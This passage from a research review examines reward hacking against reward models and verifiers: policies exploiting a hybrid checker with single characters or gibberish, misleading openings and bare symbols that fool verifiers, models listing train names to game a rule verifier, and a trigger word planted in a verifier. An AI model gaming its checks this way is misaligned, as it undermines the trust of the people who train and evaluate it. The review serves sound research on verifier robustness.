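|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5 |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8B | 71.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9 |

The largest model does worse than two smaller ones, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. But it does about 10 points better than the 1.8-billion-parameter model from its own family, consistent with the scaling experiments. The two models with 8 billion parameters are 12 points apart, so how developers build and train a reward model can matter as much as a tenfold difference in size.

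*HARVE* also shows that a reward model can become more robust without gaining any parameters. The reward models it tests turn an answer into a long list of numbers and compute the score as a weighted sum of them. For each type of flaw that leads to wrong scores, the method calculates how the numbers for flawed answers differ on average from those for sound ones. It then adjusts the weights so that these differences count less towards the score. On the types of flaw chosen for correction, this raised the success rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points across the eight models. The test used fixed answers, and the paper's main results don't include training a policy against the edited models.

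### Hand-written rules and trained verifiers

Comparing a neural network with a program differs from comparing two networks. DeepSeek preferred rules because it expected policies to hack neural reward models. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested both rules and neural models on mathematics problems with known answers.

More than 99 percent of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14 percent of correct answers. In one case the expected answer was π/4, and the rules rejected 45°, which is the same angle. On general science questions, they rejected 42 to 65 percent of correct answers. The rules rejected correct answers from stronger models more often, partly because those models solved harder problems whose answers can take many forms.

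To recover those answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecks any answer the rules reject. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the rules alone averaged 55.0 percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. When it was trained with the hybrid verifier, using an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers, the average was 57.3 percent.

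They then fine-tuned that checker on examples of correct verification. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognized 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent, and its acceptances became more reliable. But after about 450 training steps, the policy began to exploit it. The training reward surged while the reward from GPT-4o, the gold judge, fell steeply. The policy was submitting a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. Its best accuracy before the collapse was 55.6 percent, barely above the result with rules alone. On science questions, the policy trained with the fine-tuned checker scored 35.9 percent, slightly below its accuracy before training.

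The hybrid design made this possible because an answer passes if either checker accepts it. This is the same as taking the higher of the two scores, so the policy only has to exploit the weaker checker. Taking the lower score would have blocked the gibberish, which the rules reject, but would also have brought back all the false rejections.

Huang and colleagues did not see the policy hack the rules, the off-the-shelf checker, or xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. To look for weaknesses that had not shown up in training, they gave verifiers 471 problems with deliberately bad answers. The table shows how often two of their 13 tricks worked: a bare symbol, and a misleading opening such as a claim that the answer is known to be correct.

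| Verifier | Parameters | Bare symbol accepted (%) | Misleading opening accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5B | 44.4 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 72B | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| Off-the-shelf checker | 1.5B | 23.6 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuned checker | 1.5B | 29.5 | 35.0 |
| xVerify | 0.5B | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Within a family, larger models were usually harder to exploit, but the smallest verifier in the table was harder to exploit than the 72-billion-parameter ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer has more opportunity to influence a verifier that writes out its reasoning. That would also fit Raychev and colleagues' finding that training with answer-only judges usually produced better policies, though neither paper isolates this cause.

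The off-the-shelf checker accepted a bare symbol in nearly a quarter of the tests, but the policy never exploited this flaw in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find it.

Even a single model's measured resistance depends on the test. In this experiment, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2 percent of bad answers, averaged over the full set of tricks. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled the same model 66.8 percent of the time.

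### Rules that a model learned to game

Policies can also hack rules when the rules test the wrong thing. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier checked whether the proposed rule gave the right labels for the same trains. A model could therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any pattern.

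Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B, against this verifier. They also scored its answers with a stricter check that gives every train and car a new name before applying the rule. An answer that only lists names fails after the renaming, while a rule about red cars still works. The two scores rose together until about step 250, when the stricter score levelled off and the training reward kept climbing. After 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. When they trained a second copy on the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero.

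Leading models took the same shortcut. On the 250 hardest tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano took it 184 times and the larger GPT-5 only once. Models never took it if, as far as Helff and colleagues could tell, they had not been trained using reinforcement learning with verifiers.

Each of the two verifiers is a fixed program that learns nothing from data, so capacity can't explain why the policy exploited only one of them. Renaming the trains makes the verifier's program slightly longer and prevents the exploit, because the policy no longer gains anything by using the names.

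### Why these results are compatible

Gao et al. and Raychev et al. each compared networks from one family, trained on labels from the same source. Among such networks, a larger one usually makes fewer errors. Huang et al. compared networks with programs, which make different kinds of errors. A program that matches final answers errs mostly by rejecting correct answers in unfamiliar formats, whereas a language model is more likely to accept wrong answers. A larger reward model can therefore be safer than a smaller one, while an answer-matching program is safer than either.

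Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model. The train verifier is a program that accepts bad answers. They also cite a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0 percent of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

Their review also explains why error rates predict so little. Let a be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. If these errors are random, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to

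J = 1 − a − b

On one mathematics benchmark, rules had a = 0 and b = 0.104, so J was about 0.90. A language-model verifier had a = 0.336 and b = 0.162, so J was about 0.50. As long as J is positive, correct answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones, and random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment, randomly reversing the rewards for 40 percent of the questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent.

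A policy can learn to trigger an error that depends on the wording of an answer, but not a random one. When researchers made a verifier accept any wrong answer that contained the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. A fixed test set might contain very few such answers, so the verifier could look almost perfect before training. False rejections are usually less dangerous, but a policy can adapt to them too. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that switched to Chinese because the verifier rejected answers in English.

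None of these experiments measures capacity in the formal sense, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to it. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker had as many parameters as the original but was easier to hack, and the edits in *HARVE* improved reward models without adding parameters. Larger language models also tend to contain more knowledge before they are trained as judges, so a larger judge's advantage may come from that knowledge instead of its flexibility.

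A more direct test would start from one pretrained model and vary how many of its parameters the reward training may change, from only the weights in the final sum to all of them. If training adjusted only those weights, the VC dimension of the model's comparisons could not exceed their number. The reward models would all have the same size, initial knowledge and preference data, so a difference in how easily policies hack them would be much better evidence about capacity.
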